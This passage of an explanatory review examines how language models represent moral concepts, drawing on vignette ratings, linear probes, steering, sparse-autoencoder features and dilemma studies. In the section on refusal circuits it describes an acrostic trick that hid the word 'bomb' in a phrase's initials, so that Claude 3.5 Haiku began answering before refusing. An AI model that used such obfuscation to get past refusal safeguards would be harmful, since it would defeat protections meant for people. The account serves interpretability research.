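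Li and colleagues' 23-model result is still evidence against a plain prototype model, which compares cases across the whole space and gives every dimension the same weight. If language models judged acts that way, care and harm would have to be well separated overall, and the result is evidence that they aren't. It is much weaker evidence against a prototype model that gives most of its weight to a few morally relevant dimensions.

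### How models rate moral vignettes

Models give far more orderly results when researchers ask them directly. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models from six companies rate 116 short scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). The scenes are the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015 together with ratings from Americans. Each describes a violation of one moral foundation or, for comparison, a breach of a social convention. In one, a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway, and in another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

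The models ranked the foundations roughly as people did, with some systematic differences. On average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less wrong. The gap was widest for loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave especially low ratings. Most models rated the breaches of convention, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone, close to zero. Only Meta's and xAI's models rated these breaches at least as harshly as people did.

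Kirgis suggests that models may give loyalty less weight because it often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. The employee in the vignette, for example, is presumably telling the truth about his company. The study did not test this idea, and it could not show whether the differences come from pretraining or post-training.

In Kirgis's study, the larger and more capable models from nearly every company gave ratings further from the human ones. Li and colleagues found that greater size did not correct models' internal categories. The two results are compatible, but they come from different methods and probably from largely different models, since most of those Kirgis tested are closed and outsiders can't inspect their activations. The newest models Kirgis tested date from the first half of 2025, and developers have released several generations since.

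Kirgis also checked whether the foundations correlate as Moral Foundations Theory predicts. When a company's models were relatively severe about loyalty, they also tended to be severe about authority and sanctity, which fits the theory. But care and fairness, which the theory groups together, were not strongly related, while care was closely related to both authority and sanctity. These correlations describe how models differ from one another, so they don't show whether any single model stores loyalty and authority close together.

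### Why a high correlation can mislead

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes similar work led by Matthew Grizzard. His team compared ratings by two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The two sets of ratings were highly correlated, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's on 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts worse than people did and good or neutral acts better, and they used little of the rating scale.

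A high correlation across good and bad acts is also weak evidence that a model grades the acts within each group as people do. Suppose people rate three bad acts 1, 2 and 3 on a nine-point scale, and three good acts 7, 8 and 9. A model rates the same acts 3, 2, 1, 9, 8 and 7. The model has reversed the order within both groups, but the ordinary correlation is still 50/58, or 0.86, because the gap between good and bad acts is much larger than the differences within each group.

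The same caution applies to Kirgis's main comparison. A model could get the average wrongness of each moral foundation roughly right and still rank individual betrayals in the wrong order. A typicality test has to compare cases within one category, and neither main result does that.

Both studies measured severity, so a model could match people's ratings of all 116 vignettes without representing some as better examples of their moral foundation than others.

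### Graded answers from ungraded activations

Even if a test asked about typicality directly, a model could give graded answers without a graded internal arrangement. Answers and internal arrangement already differed in Guarini's small network, where the verdict on one killing case went against the nearest average in the hidden layer. A language model has many more layers between an activation and the answer, and they can turn a small difference into a large one.

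How researchers calculate ratings can also produce intermediate scores. For some models, Kirgis averaged the three most likely ratings, weighted by their probabilities. A model that puts 60 per cent on "somewhat wrong" (2) and 40 per cent on "very wrong" (3) then scores 2.4. For the other models, Kirgis averaged ten separate answers, so six 2s and four 3s would also give 2.4. A score between two whole numbers may reflect either fine distinctions of degree or indecision between two coarse verdicts.

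Whether researchers find moral gradients in a model's activations probably also depends on the model's task. Answering "how wrong is this?" calls for an estimate of severity, which the model may not compute when it only reads a sentence about an amputee. Outside morality, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* ranked animals by speed using activations from prompts that supplied a relevant context. Moral gradients that seem absent under one prompt could therefore appear when researchers ask a question that calls for them.

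### What a weak gradient leaves open

Taken at face value, weak typicality gradients suggest that language models don't have the same moral prototypes as people. They are stronger evidence against some ways of representing moral concepts than against others.

The rule hypothesis fits weak gradients most easily, but a rule still has to separate the cases it covers from those it doesn't. A rule about harm would be useless if it didn't distinguish harm from care, so Li and colleagues' first finding is as hard to reconcile with rules as with prototypes, unless a small part of the activations encodes the distinction.

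If a model represents moral concepts as exemplars, it should grade a case by how similar it is to the cases it has stored. If heavy news coverage made one notorious fraud the model's standard of comparison, its ratings might fall sharply as cases became less like that fraud, yet still correlate poorly with people's ratings.

A model would also match human rankings poorly if its prototype differed from people's. Novels and news reports often describe extreme cruelty, so a prototype of cruelty averaged from text could be closer to torture than to playground teasing. A category with several centres would also fit a single human ranking badly. For example, a model might have one cluster for cheating in exams and another for cheating in marriage, with little in between.

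Researchers could test whether a model has no gradient or one that differs from people's. They would measure how far each act lies from the model's own average for the category, then check whether the model is less certain that the category applies to acts further out. If it is, the model has a gradient, even where people would order the acts differently. To compare the model with people, researchers would need people to rate how good an example of dishonesty each act is, using acts matched on severity as Landy and Bartels matched theirs. They should also ask whether each act is dishonest at all, since people give graded ratings even to members of strictly defined categories, such as odd numbers.

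## What probes and features show inside models

Li and colleagues compared moral acts across the whole of each model's activation space and found only weak categories. Other researchers get much clearer results by looking for single directions that carry moral information. Researchers can also steer a model along a direction to test whether it affects the model's answers. How much they can learn from a direction about whether the model uses rules, prototypes or exemplars depends on how they calculated it.

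### A direction for each moral foundation

For *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Chenxiao Yu, Bowen Yi and colleagues studied seven pairs of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The researchers started with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, the short scenes that Kirgis had models rate, and used another language model to expand each category to about 200 scenes. The categories were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with breaches of social convention as a control.

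Each model read every scene, and the researchers recorded its activation at the last word, layer by layer. They then subtracted one average from another:

care direction = average activation for care scenes − average activation for contrast scenes

The contrast scenes came from the other foundations or the breaches of convention. After scaling the direction to length 1, the researchers could score any new text by taking the dot product of its activation and the direction. A higher score means the activation lies further towards the care end.

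A direction calculated from vignettes might capture only how vignettes are written, so Yu and colleagues tested theirs on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, leaving the labels out of the models' input. For all five foundations and all seven base models, posts labelled with a foundation scored higher on average than comparison posts at the layer where the difference was greatest. The gaps ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If the scores form two bell curves of equal width, a labelled post would outscore a comparison post about 55 per cent of the time with the smallest gap and 69 per cent with the largest, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The directions carry over to ordinary writing, but they would classify individual posts poorly.

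The gaps exist in base models, so the distinctions must come at least partly from learning to predict text. Instruction tuning did not affect the gaps uniformly. The gap for care grew by 0.35 in the smaller Llama model, while all five gaps shrank in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

### Why an average cannot confirm a prototype

The care direction has the same formula as w − p, the difference between averages that sets the boundary in a prototype model. This doesn't show that the language model compares new cases with averages, because the researchers did the averaging. They could have done the same with any two groups of labelled cases, however the labels came about.

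The six acts in the earlier worked example illustrate this. The wrong acts averaged (0.9, 0.8) for deception and harm, and the permissible ones averaged (0.4, 0.17). The difference between these averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction of (0.62, 0.78). A judge who applied the rule about deception, with its exception for slight harm, would label the six acts the same way as one who used prototypes or one who used exemplars, so the direction would be the same for all three. It would also give harm more weight than deception, although the rule is mainly about deception.

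The Reddit result still excludes some arrangements. If a foundation's cases formed two clusters on opposite sides of all the other cases, their average could fall in the middle of the others, and the difference between the two averages would not separate the groups. When that difference does separate them, it shows that the groups lie to some extent on different sides of a boundary. Rules, prototypes and exemplars can all produce this arrangement.

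Yu and colleagues also take the separate directions as support for Moral Foundations Theory over Schein and Gray's account, in which people compare every wrong with one template of harm. The method is poorly suited to deciding between the two, because a harm template activated by every violation would contribute to both the average for care and the average for the other foundations, and the subtraction would remove it. The separate directions show that the foundations differ, but they don't rule out a common core.

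### Features and steering

The researchers next used sparse autoencoders to break the foundation directions into narrower parts. For each foundation, they selected the ten features closest to it in direction. To interpret each feature, they had GPT-5.1 describe the passages that activated it most among 50,000 web documents, and people checked the descriptions. In the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, the features for care fell into separate groups for physical suffering and emotional distress.

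This looks like a category with several summaries, as in SUSTAIN, rather than one prototype of harm. But a sparse autoencoder would probably split a single broad concept too, because it is built to separate activations into narrow components.

Features can also be active without affecting a verdict. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, recorded the model's internal activity on 54 moral prompts, including trolley problems with different switching mechanisms. Their study was observational, so it can't establish which of the active features cause a judgment.

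To test for causal effects, Yu and colleagues steered each model by adding a multiple of a moral foundation's direction to the activations at one layer while the model filled in a standard questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose with positive multiples and fell with negative ones, almost in proportion. Steering with the ten selected features had at least as strong an effect as steering with the whole direction in 17 of the 20 combinations tested, some of which involved base models.

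The directions therefore influence moral answers, but it is unclear how. Adding the loyalty direction might strengthen the input to a rule about loyalty, move the activation towards a prototype of betrayal, or move it closer to many stored examples of betrayal at once. In addition, a questionnaire measures how much weight a model gives to loyalty in general, while the three hypotheses are about how it decides that a particular act is disloyal.

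### Six probes and the angles between them

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson trained linear probes to tell moral sentences from neutral ones and measured the angles between the probes' directions. A language model wrote 240 pairs of sentences, 40 for each of six moral foundations, including liberty. Each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, grammar and topic. For each foundation and layer, a probe was trained on 32 pairs and tested on the other eight. In the main model, the base model OLMo-2 1B, the probe for every foundation reached perfect accuracy on at least one layer. With only 16 test sentences, the true accuracy could still be as low as 79 per cent.

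A probe's weights define a direction. The cosine similarity between the six probes' directions would be close to 1 if they had all learned only to detect that a sentence involves morality, and close to 0 if the foundations had nothing in common inside the model. Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes for six non-moral properties (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) to see what cosine similarity the method produces by itself.

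| Directions compared | Average cosine | Equivalent angle |
|---|---|---|
| Six moral foundations, each with its own matched neutral sentences | 0.26 | 75° |
| Six non-moral properties, each with its own matched neutral sentences | 0.013 | 89° |
| Six non-moral properties, all with the same neutral sentences | 0.53 | 58° |

Such a result can easily be an artefact, as the last row shows. When all the probes use the same neutral sentences, each partly learns what those sentences are like, so the directions end up close together even for unrelated properties. Matched sentences remove this effect, but the moral directions still have something in common. This shared part might be a general sense of wrongdoing, as Schein and Gray's template would suggest, or merely emotional charge, since sentences about cruelty and treason are both upsetting. Reblitz-Richardson identifies a control that would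 help decide between the two, using emotional but non-moral sentences, but did not run it.

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty should lie closer to one another than to loyalty, authority and sanctity. The directions showed no sign of this grouping, with p-values between 0.40 and 0.80. However, the test could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold. Six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the predicted division would fit best by chance one time in ten. Care and sanctity paired most consistently, clustering together at 10 of 16 layers. In Landy and Bartels's experiments, by contrast, people treated sanctity as relatively separate from care.

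### How stable is a moral direction?

Each probe had 2,049 adjustable parameters and 64 training sentences. Many different boundaries would separate so few points perfectly, so the direction of any one might be partly accidental. Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on resampled sets of the same pairs, and in the middle and later layers the new directions usually had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the originals.

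Changing the dataset had a much larger effect. In the larger OLMo-2 7B, Reblitz-Richardson calculated directions as differences of averages, first from the 240 pairs and then from 30 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes. The two directions for the same foundation were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of 0.07 to 0.21, though these were above chance. Within the 240 pairs, directions for *different* foundations had an average cosine of 0.41 by the same method. A direction labelled "care" therefore depended more on the sentences than on the foundation. There were only five vignettes per foundation, and more might have brought the directions closer, but until somebody shows this, the phrase "the model's care direction" is misleading.

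The direction also depends on how it is calculated. On the same sentences, the probe directions and the differences of averages had cosines of about 0.7, or an angle of roughly 45 degrees. If each category were spread equally in every direction around its average, the two methods would agree given enough data. The disagreement might mean that the spread is uneven, in which case the nearest average would be a poor guide to category membership, or it might result from having only 64 sentences. A larger dataset would distinguish these explanations and provide information about the shape of moral categories that a difference of averages alone can't.

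The other models gave similar results, including OLMoE, which sends each piece of text through a few of its many specialized subnetworks. But all three are base models from one developer, Ai2, with about 1 to 7 billion parameters.

### Dilemmas and their parts

Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether a model represents a conflict between two foundations as a combination of the two. The test used 20 short scenarios for each of the 15 possible pairs of foundations. In one care-versus-authority scenario, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Reblitz-Richardson trained another set of probes to distinguish these scenarios from matched neutral ones.

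If the dilemma were simply care plus authority, its direction would lie in the flat plane that contains the care and authority directions. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of it did:

share = (length of the dilemma direction's shadow on the plane)²

The dilemma direction has a length of 1, so the share is 1 when the direction lies in the plane and 0 when it is at right angles to it. At each pair's best layer, the share averaged 0.118, compared with 0.044 for planes made from two foundations that had no part in the dilemma and about 0.001 for random directions. The component foundations are therefore present, in nearly equal amounts, but they account for only about 12 per cent of the dilemma direction, which is about 70 degrees from the plane.

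Reblitz-Richardson suggests that much of the remainder represents the conflict itself. It may instead reflect a difference in format, since the dilemmas were small stories and the single-foundation sentences were plain statements. The paper's clustering results support this second explanation. In the full space, the dilemma directions and the foundation directions formed separate clusters, but when Reblitz-Richardson kept only the part of each direction that lay in the space spanned by the six foundation directions, dilemmas clustered with the foundations they involved. Stories that involve a single foundation would be a useful control, because a remainder that reflects conflict should be absent from them.

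A large remainder would fit all three hypotheses. A rule for settling conflicts might need a representation of the conflict, a prototype could summarize typical dilemmas, and an exemplar model could compare the nurse's story with other stories about nurses.

### Moral goodness and good grammar

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether language models separate moral, grammatical and economic value, which people do with little trouble. The study used 17 sentences about acts ranging from very immoral to very moral, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. A second set left the grammar unchanged and added a background object, so that someone donating a kidney might notice a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega on the nurse's wrist. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

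Many open models mixed moral judgments with judgments of grammar or price. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages at 9.29. Its price estimates correlated at 0.73 with people's moral ratings of the act and at about 0.3 with the real price. The closed models judged grammar well, but morality also affected price estimates in several of them. GPT-5.4 nano's price estimates correlated at 0.46 with the moral ratings.

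In this test, moral information distorted Qwen's other judgments, but grammatical errors and the price of the watch hardly affected its moral ratings, which had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. A plain exemplar model might have let such irrelevant details affect its moral verdict, but only if they matched something in the stored cases. Such a match seems unlikely, since few stories about kidney donors mention watches.

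Cho and colleagues calculated directions inside the models for moral, grammatical and economic value, each as a difference between average activations, and scored the sentences along each one. In Qwen, moral and grammatical scores had a correlation of 0.75 at one layer. Cho and colleagues describe the directions as close to one another, but scores can be correlated even when the directions are at right angles. For example, the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) have perfectly correlated scores on two perpendicular axes.

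Cho and colleagues found stronger evidence by intervening on the model. While Qwen estimated prices, they reversed the part of its activations that lay along the moral direction. The correlation between its estimates and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Reversal also improved its grammar ratings but did not affect unrelated ratings, such as the size of animals. They chose reversal because removing the direction, for reasons they don't know, had no reliable effect even on moral ratings.

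Both base and instruction-tuned models mixed moral goodness with the goodness of sentences and objects in their activations. The researchers suspect that this begins with language, since people use the word "good" for all three. A direction that separates good deeds from bad ones may therefore represent approval more broadly. Anyone who trains a moral direction could easily miss this without testing it on non-moral examples, such as spelling mistakes and wristwatches.

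### Readable and used

In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz give a clear example of information that a probe can read but a model doesn't use. They wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract description of each of 100 morally difficult events from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. They then asked the model whether the actions were justified and measured how much higher it scored "Yes" than "No".

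A linear probe distinguished sympathetic from condemning descriptions with 92 per cent accuracy in the base version of Gemma-3-4B and 97 per cent in the instruction-tuned version. In the tuned model, sympathetic wording raised the score for "Yes" relative to "No" by an average of 12.18, enough to multiply the odds of "Yes" by nearly 200,000. In the base model, the average change was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

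The researchers measured the angle between two directions in each model to see what had changed. The first was the difference between the average activations for sympathetic and condemning descriptions, and the second was the direction that raises "Yes" over "No" in the output. At layer 25, they were 87 degrees apart in the base model, so moving along one had almost no effect on the other. In the tuned model, the angle was 72 degrees.

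They also copied activations between descriptions. Inserting the activation from a condemning description at layer 20 of the tuned model moved the model's verdict on the sympathetic version 89 per cent of the way to the condemning verdict. The reverse swap moved the verdict 52 per cent of the way to the sympathetic one. Ten attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, accounted for 59 per cent of the difference between the verdicts. At layer 25, the model did not use the same pathway for descriptions of food and weather in a positive or negative tone.

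Sympathetic wording also affected verdicts in nine other instruction-tuned models, but only Gemma was compared with a base model. Base models are poor at answering questions because they have learned only to continue text. The base model may therefore have shown no effect because it wasn't forming a verdict at all, rather than because the description didn't influence its verdict.

Yu and colleagues did change base models' moral answers by steering. The two findings are compatible because steering adds a push that the text doesn't supply, so a direction can change an answer even when ordinary wording doesn't. Tuning strengthened the effect of steering in the Llama and Mistral models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but Qwen base models were two to four times as responsive as their tuned versions.

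The structure that a probe can read may therefore differ from the structure behind the model's verdicts, whether that consists of rules, prototypes, or exemplars. The angles between the six OLMo directions describe what a probe can read in base models. Reblitz-Richardson reports preliminary steering experiments but does not compare the directions with random ones, so the effects might come from disturbing the activations in general.

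### From specific harms to harmful requests

Probes and averages start from categories that a researcher chose. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, instead traced the steps by which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers. They trained a set of 30 million features to stand in for part of the network and estimated how strongly each feature affects others. They then worked backwards from features that respond to harmful requests in general to find what activates those features.

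The researchers found two connected groups of features. The first group responds to particular dangers, such as backdoors in the context of hacking, and is mostly active on pretraining-like text. These features activate a second group, which responds to many sorts of harmful request, usually in a conversation between a person and an assistant. The second group then activates refusal features. When the researchers trained feature sets on pretraining text alone, very few refusal features appeared. They therefore suggest that the model learns about many kinds of harm during pretraining, and that later training connects these to a general category of harmful requests.

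A delayed refusal illustrates this dependence. When a user asked directly how to make a bomb, features for bombs and for making things combined into features for making a bomb. These activated the general features, and the model refused. In another prompt, the user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a phrase. The model spelled it out and began to answer before refusing, because the features for making a bomb were not yet active. When the researchers switched on one of these features earlier, at ten times its usual strength, the general features became active and the model could refuse at once. Switching on features for bombs in general did not have this effect.

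This arrangement resembles an abstraction over stored types. The specific features stand for kinds of danger rather than individual incidents, so they are not strictly exemplars. They are more like the clusters in SUSTAIN, where several summaries together make up one category. They could equally be the clauses of a long rule to refuse any request that concerns bombs, backdoors, or poisons. The model will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for cleaning with both together. This also looks like a rule's condition, since neither ingredient is suspicious by itself.

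The two readings lead to different predictions about requests that partly match several types. Suppose researchers activated the features for weapons and for hacking, each at half the strength that normally produces a refusal. Together they might produce a refusal if the general features add up their inputs, but not if each clause has to be satisfied separately. Lindsey and colleagues don't report such a test, but their tools would allow one.

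The researchers found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals across 200 harmful prompts, and these fell loosely into several groups. This suggests something more complicated than one straight boundary between harmful and harmless. However, they say the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the replacement network only approximates the real one. A harmful request is also different from a wrongful act. Someone who asks how to make a bomb because they are writing a novel has done nothing wrong, although answering might still be dangerous.

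### Why overall similarity misses what a probe finds

These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who often found little separation between opposed moral categories in 23 models. In the OLMo study, however, Reblitz-Richardson found both kinds of result in a single model, OLMo-2 7B. When an algorithm grouped the model's moral activations without labels, the groups barely matched the foundations. The highest agreement at any layer was 0.032, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance. Trained probes detected the foundations easily. The comparison is a little unfair, since each probe separated one foundation from neutral sentences and not from the other foundations, but Yu and colleagues' directions included contrasts between foundations and still generalized to Reddit posts.

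A distinction can barely affect overall similarity and still be easy for a later layer to detect, as with the two sentences about an elderly father. An example with more dimensions shows what this means for prototypes and exemplars. Suppose activations have 2,000 dimensions, and acts of care and acts of harm differ by six standard deviations on one dimension but vary randomly in the same way on all the others. The typical distance between two acts of the same kind is √(2 × 2,000), or 63.2 standard deviations. The typical distance between an act of care and an act of harm is √(4,000 + 36), or 63.5, which is less than half a per cent greater. Yet a probe that used only the informative dimension, with its threshold halfway between the two groups, would misclassify only about one act in 740.

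The same arithmetic weakens the 23-model result as evidence against prototypes. Choosing the nearer average is the same as scoring a case along the difference between the averages. If each average includes many acts, the random variation cancels out, and the nearest average would give almost the same answers as the probe. An exemplar model that weighted all dimensions equally would do much worse, because the squared distance between two acts is on average only 36 greater when they are of opposite kinds, while chance variation in that distance has a standard deviation of about 126.

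Real activations vary far more along some dimensions than others. A language model that stored exemplars in such a space would have to weight the moral dimensions more heavily. Otherwise, it would classify acts of cruelty mainly by who was involved and where they happened.

### Comparing the three hypotheses directly

None of these studies fitted rule, prototype and exemplar models to the same activations and compared their predictions. Psychologists have made this comparison with people's answers for decades, and most of the tools for doing the same with language models already exist.

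A suitable experiment would use several hundred short cases about one concept, such as dishonesty, matched for severity but varying separately in what the speaker believes, what the speaker intends, who benefits and how soon the truth will come out. The researchers would record the language model's activation for each case and, in a separate run, ask it whether the act is dishonest. The rule, prototype and exemplar models should predict these verdicts rather than people's labels, because the question is how the language model judges. A large share of the cases should be ones where the three models' predictions differ, such as the surprise party or the "cosy" flat.

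The rule model needs conditions to test, but the individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything by themselves. Researchers could train probes for the speaker's belief and intention and use their outputs as conditions, or select conditions from sparse autoencoder features. The prototype and exemplar models should receive the same inputs, with weights that are just as adjustable. Otherwise an exemplar model would probably lose for the statistical reason just described, however the language model represented the concept.

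The test cases should differ in kind from those used for fitting. If the researchers held out cases at random, slightly different versions of a story about a fake insurance claim might appear in both sets, and an exemplar model would look better than it should. Holding out every insurance story would be fairer. The researchers should also generate artificial verdicts from the rule, prototype, and exemplar models in turn and check that their procedure identifies which model produced them. Otherwise, the prototype model might fit best only because averages are easier to estimate.

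The exemplar hypothesis is also difficult to test because it concerns cases from the language model's own training, while the experiment would use the researchers' cases. With a model whose training text is public, such as GPT-J, the researchers could search that text for precedents and include them among the exemplars. They would also need to repeat the comparison at several layers, since a late layer may contain little except the verdict.

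The winning model should then predict what happens when researchers alter the activation for a borderline lie. If the verdict follows a rule about intention, changing only the speaker's apparent intention should reverse it abruptly at some point. If the verdict depends on a prototype, shifting the activation towards the average dishonest act should be the most efficient way to reverse it. Researchers could also shift the activation the same distance towards one notorious fraud. If that changed verdicts on lies that resemble the fraud but not on others, it would be better evidence for exemplars than any of the directions found so far.

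## Exceptions, dilemmas and borderline cases

A language model's verdicts on hard cases can help distinguish the three hypotheses even without access to its activations. Suppose someone asks to go to the front of a queue, and a researcher varies the delay for everyone else from ten seconds to ten minutes. If the model applies a rule without exceptions, it will judge the request wrong every time. If the rule has an exception for delays under a minute, the verdict will change abruptly at one minute. If the model uses a prototype, its approval should fall gradually as the delay grows. If it uses exemplars, its approval could be irregular. It might accept a four-minute delay for a passenger about to miss a flight, because the case resembles a familiar story, but reject a three-minute delay for a less familiar reason.

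### Breaking a rule for a good reason

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) presented MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 short cases in which someone might be justified in breaking a rule. The rules forbid jumping a queue, interfering with someone else's property and "cannonballing" into the pool at a summer camp. People distinguished sharply between similar cases. For example, 88 per cent would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar order without waiting, but only 5 per cent would let a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours skip to the front.

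The researchers invented the pool rule, so nobody could have memorized its exceptions. When the rule was meant to prevent noise, 70 per cent of people allowed a girl to cannonball to escape a bee. When it was meant to keep water off the children's art, only 32 per cent made an exception for a girl who was too small to make much noise but made a big splash. Jin and colleagues think that people consider what a rule is for and what else is at stake. This explanation fits the theory view better than the idea that people store a list of exceptions, although people could also have compared the bee with emergencies that excuse breaking other rules.

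The language models of 2022 did poorly. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, agreed with the majority of people in 64 per cent of cases, while answering "no" every time would have scored 61 per cent. Nearly 99 per cent of its mistakes were refusals to allow an exception, which could reflect either a bare rule or a general tendency to answer "no". Two other models, RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-xxlarge, erred almost exclusively in the opposite direction, allowing exceptions that people rejected. A model could show either pattern without having a concept of queue-jumping.

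Jin and colleagues then had InstructGPT answer a series of questions before giving its verdict, including what the rule was for and who would gain or lose. Its F1 score, which penalizes a model for giving the same answer to everything, rose from 54 to 64 out of 100. Almost all the improvement came from the queue cases. On the property cases it scored 71, the same as a model that always answers "no". InstructGPT also did worse than random guessing on the question about the rule's purpose. The intermediate questions made it more willing to allow exceptions, but there is little sign that this was because it understood the rule's purpose.

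The researchers also checked whether stories with similar wording received similar verdicts, as they might if the model judged each story by its surface resemblance to others. The correlation was only 0.19 over the whole set. It was 0.90 for stories that mentioned a bathroom and −0.87 for those that mentioned a hundred, though small groups can easily produce extreme correlations. The low overall correlation is evidence against crude word matching, but an exemplar model could use a measure of similarity that depends little on wording.

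### Adding a reason to break the rule

More recent models still tend to favour rules, but they are sensitive to context. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a common moral rule. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers wrote up to three variations on each dilemma. One spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaced a stranger with someone close, so the hostages became "your family".

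They put each version to each model 60 times, using three forms of the question and both orders of the answers, and recorded how often it chose to break the rule. The contextual shift is

shift = share of rule-breaking answers with the added context − share without it

In the plain versions, 19 of the 22 models broke the rule less than half the time in their median scenario. For most developers, newer releases followed the rule more often than older ones. Yet nearly all the models broke it more often when the context changed, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that followed the rule more often in the plain versions were not reliably less sensitive to context.

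A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of a similar size but in a different order. The table gives the average shifts in percentage points. The model figures come from the 108 dilemmas that had all three variations.

| | Consequences | Suffering | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| Open models | 11.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Closed models | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |

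Relationships influenced people's choices most, while stated consequences most influenced the models'. Survey participants were told to go with their gut feeling, which may have reduced the effect of consequences on their choices. When a scenario contained an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, added context changed people's choices considerably but hardly affected the models'.

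A rule without exceptions predicts no shift, so these results are evidence against it. They are less useful for deciding between a rule with exceptions and a prototype, because the same average shift can come from two different patterns. Suppose a model's willingness to break the rule rises by an average of ten percentage points across 100 dilemmas. It might rise from 20 to 30 per cent in every dilemma, as a prototype would suggest if each added detail moved the case slightly closer to permissible acts. Or it might rise from 0 to 100 per cent in ten dilemmas and stay the same in the other 90, as it would if the context triggered an exception.

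Sauter and Schirmer therefore also counted how often models reversed their preference when consequences or suffering were added to a dilemma. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 often did, although they were rarely close to evenly divided on the plain dilemmas. Most models also gave nearly unanimous answers to individual dilemmas, even when their averages were moderate. This looks more like a rule with exceptions than a gradual change in judgment. But the added consequences mostly made explicit what the story already implied, so a rule with an exception for saving lives should have covered the plain version too, unless the model had failed to detect that lives were at stake.

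The study had no control in which the added detail was morally irrelevant, so some of the shift may come from giving one option more attention. Steering could also increase or decrease the shifts in one small Llama model. The average changed smoothly with steering strength, but many abrupt reversals could again produce a smooth average.

A finer scale would help show the shape of the border. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) nearly provides one. It tests sixteen combinations of how serious a matter is and how close the person involved is to whoever must decide whether to report it. The models' own decisions were closer to what they judged morally right than to what they predicted people would do. The models also gave loyalty more weight as closeness increased, especially when predicting people's behaviour. Researchers who want to locate a model's border must therefore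 ask the same question throughout, since "what is right?" and "what would people do?" may have different borders.

### Good and bad acts by the same person

Real people have usually done both good and bad things. A model's moral judgment is compositional if its overall judgment of a person follows from its judgments of the person's separate acts. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models which of two people was morally better, first when each person had done one thing and then when each had done two. They studied the models' verdicts rather than their activations, about which Reblitz-Richardson's dilemma directions raised a related question. Each person's two acts were unrelated, so the study does not show how models judge a single act with good and bad features, such as a kind lie.

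The researchers calculated Elo ratings from the models' choices, using the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. Each model rated 229 single acts and 160 people who had each done two acts. The acts fell into five levels and included minor virtues (returning a lost wallet), extreme virtues (running into a burning building to save a stranger), minor wrongs (punching a friend in an argument) and extreme wrongs (poisoning a neighbour's dog).

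The summed ratings of a person's two acts explained 73 per cent of the variation in the ratings of people, but did not account for one consistent pattern. Every model rated people with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong above people with two minor virtues, by 35 points on average, although the summed ratings of their acts were almost the same (2,119 and 2,120). This effect is small, since a 35-point lead on the usual Elo scale means winning about 55 per cent of comparisons.

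The result counts against a strict rule that anyone who has done wrong is worse than anyone who hasn't. It fits better with a graded account, in which each act adds to or subtracts from a total. A prototype model can work this way because its verdict depends on a weighted sum of features. A plain sum doesn't explain the extra weight of the extreme virtue, though. A hero prototype might explain it, if saving a stranger from a fire makes the whole person resemble a hero. Exemplars might too, since stories about heroes often mention their faults. Rules could also produce the pattern, for example if a model ranked people by their most extreme act and then adjusted for the other. Zhang and colleagues did not fit any of these models to their data, and with only two acts per person they could not tell adding from averaging.

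The researchers also gave 25 people ten of the comparisons. When one person's acts were clearly better overall, 91 per cent of the human choices matched the models' preference. In five other comparisons, one person had shown an extreme virtue and committed a minor wrong, while the other had shown two minor virtues. Only 62 per cent of the human choices matched the models' preference in these five, although all ten models preferred the same person in each.

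### Two patients and one kidney

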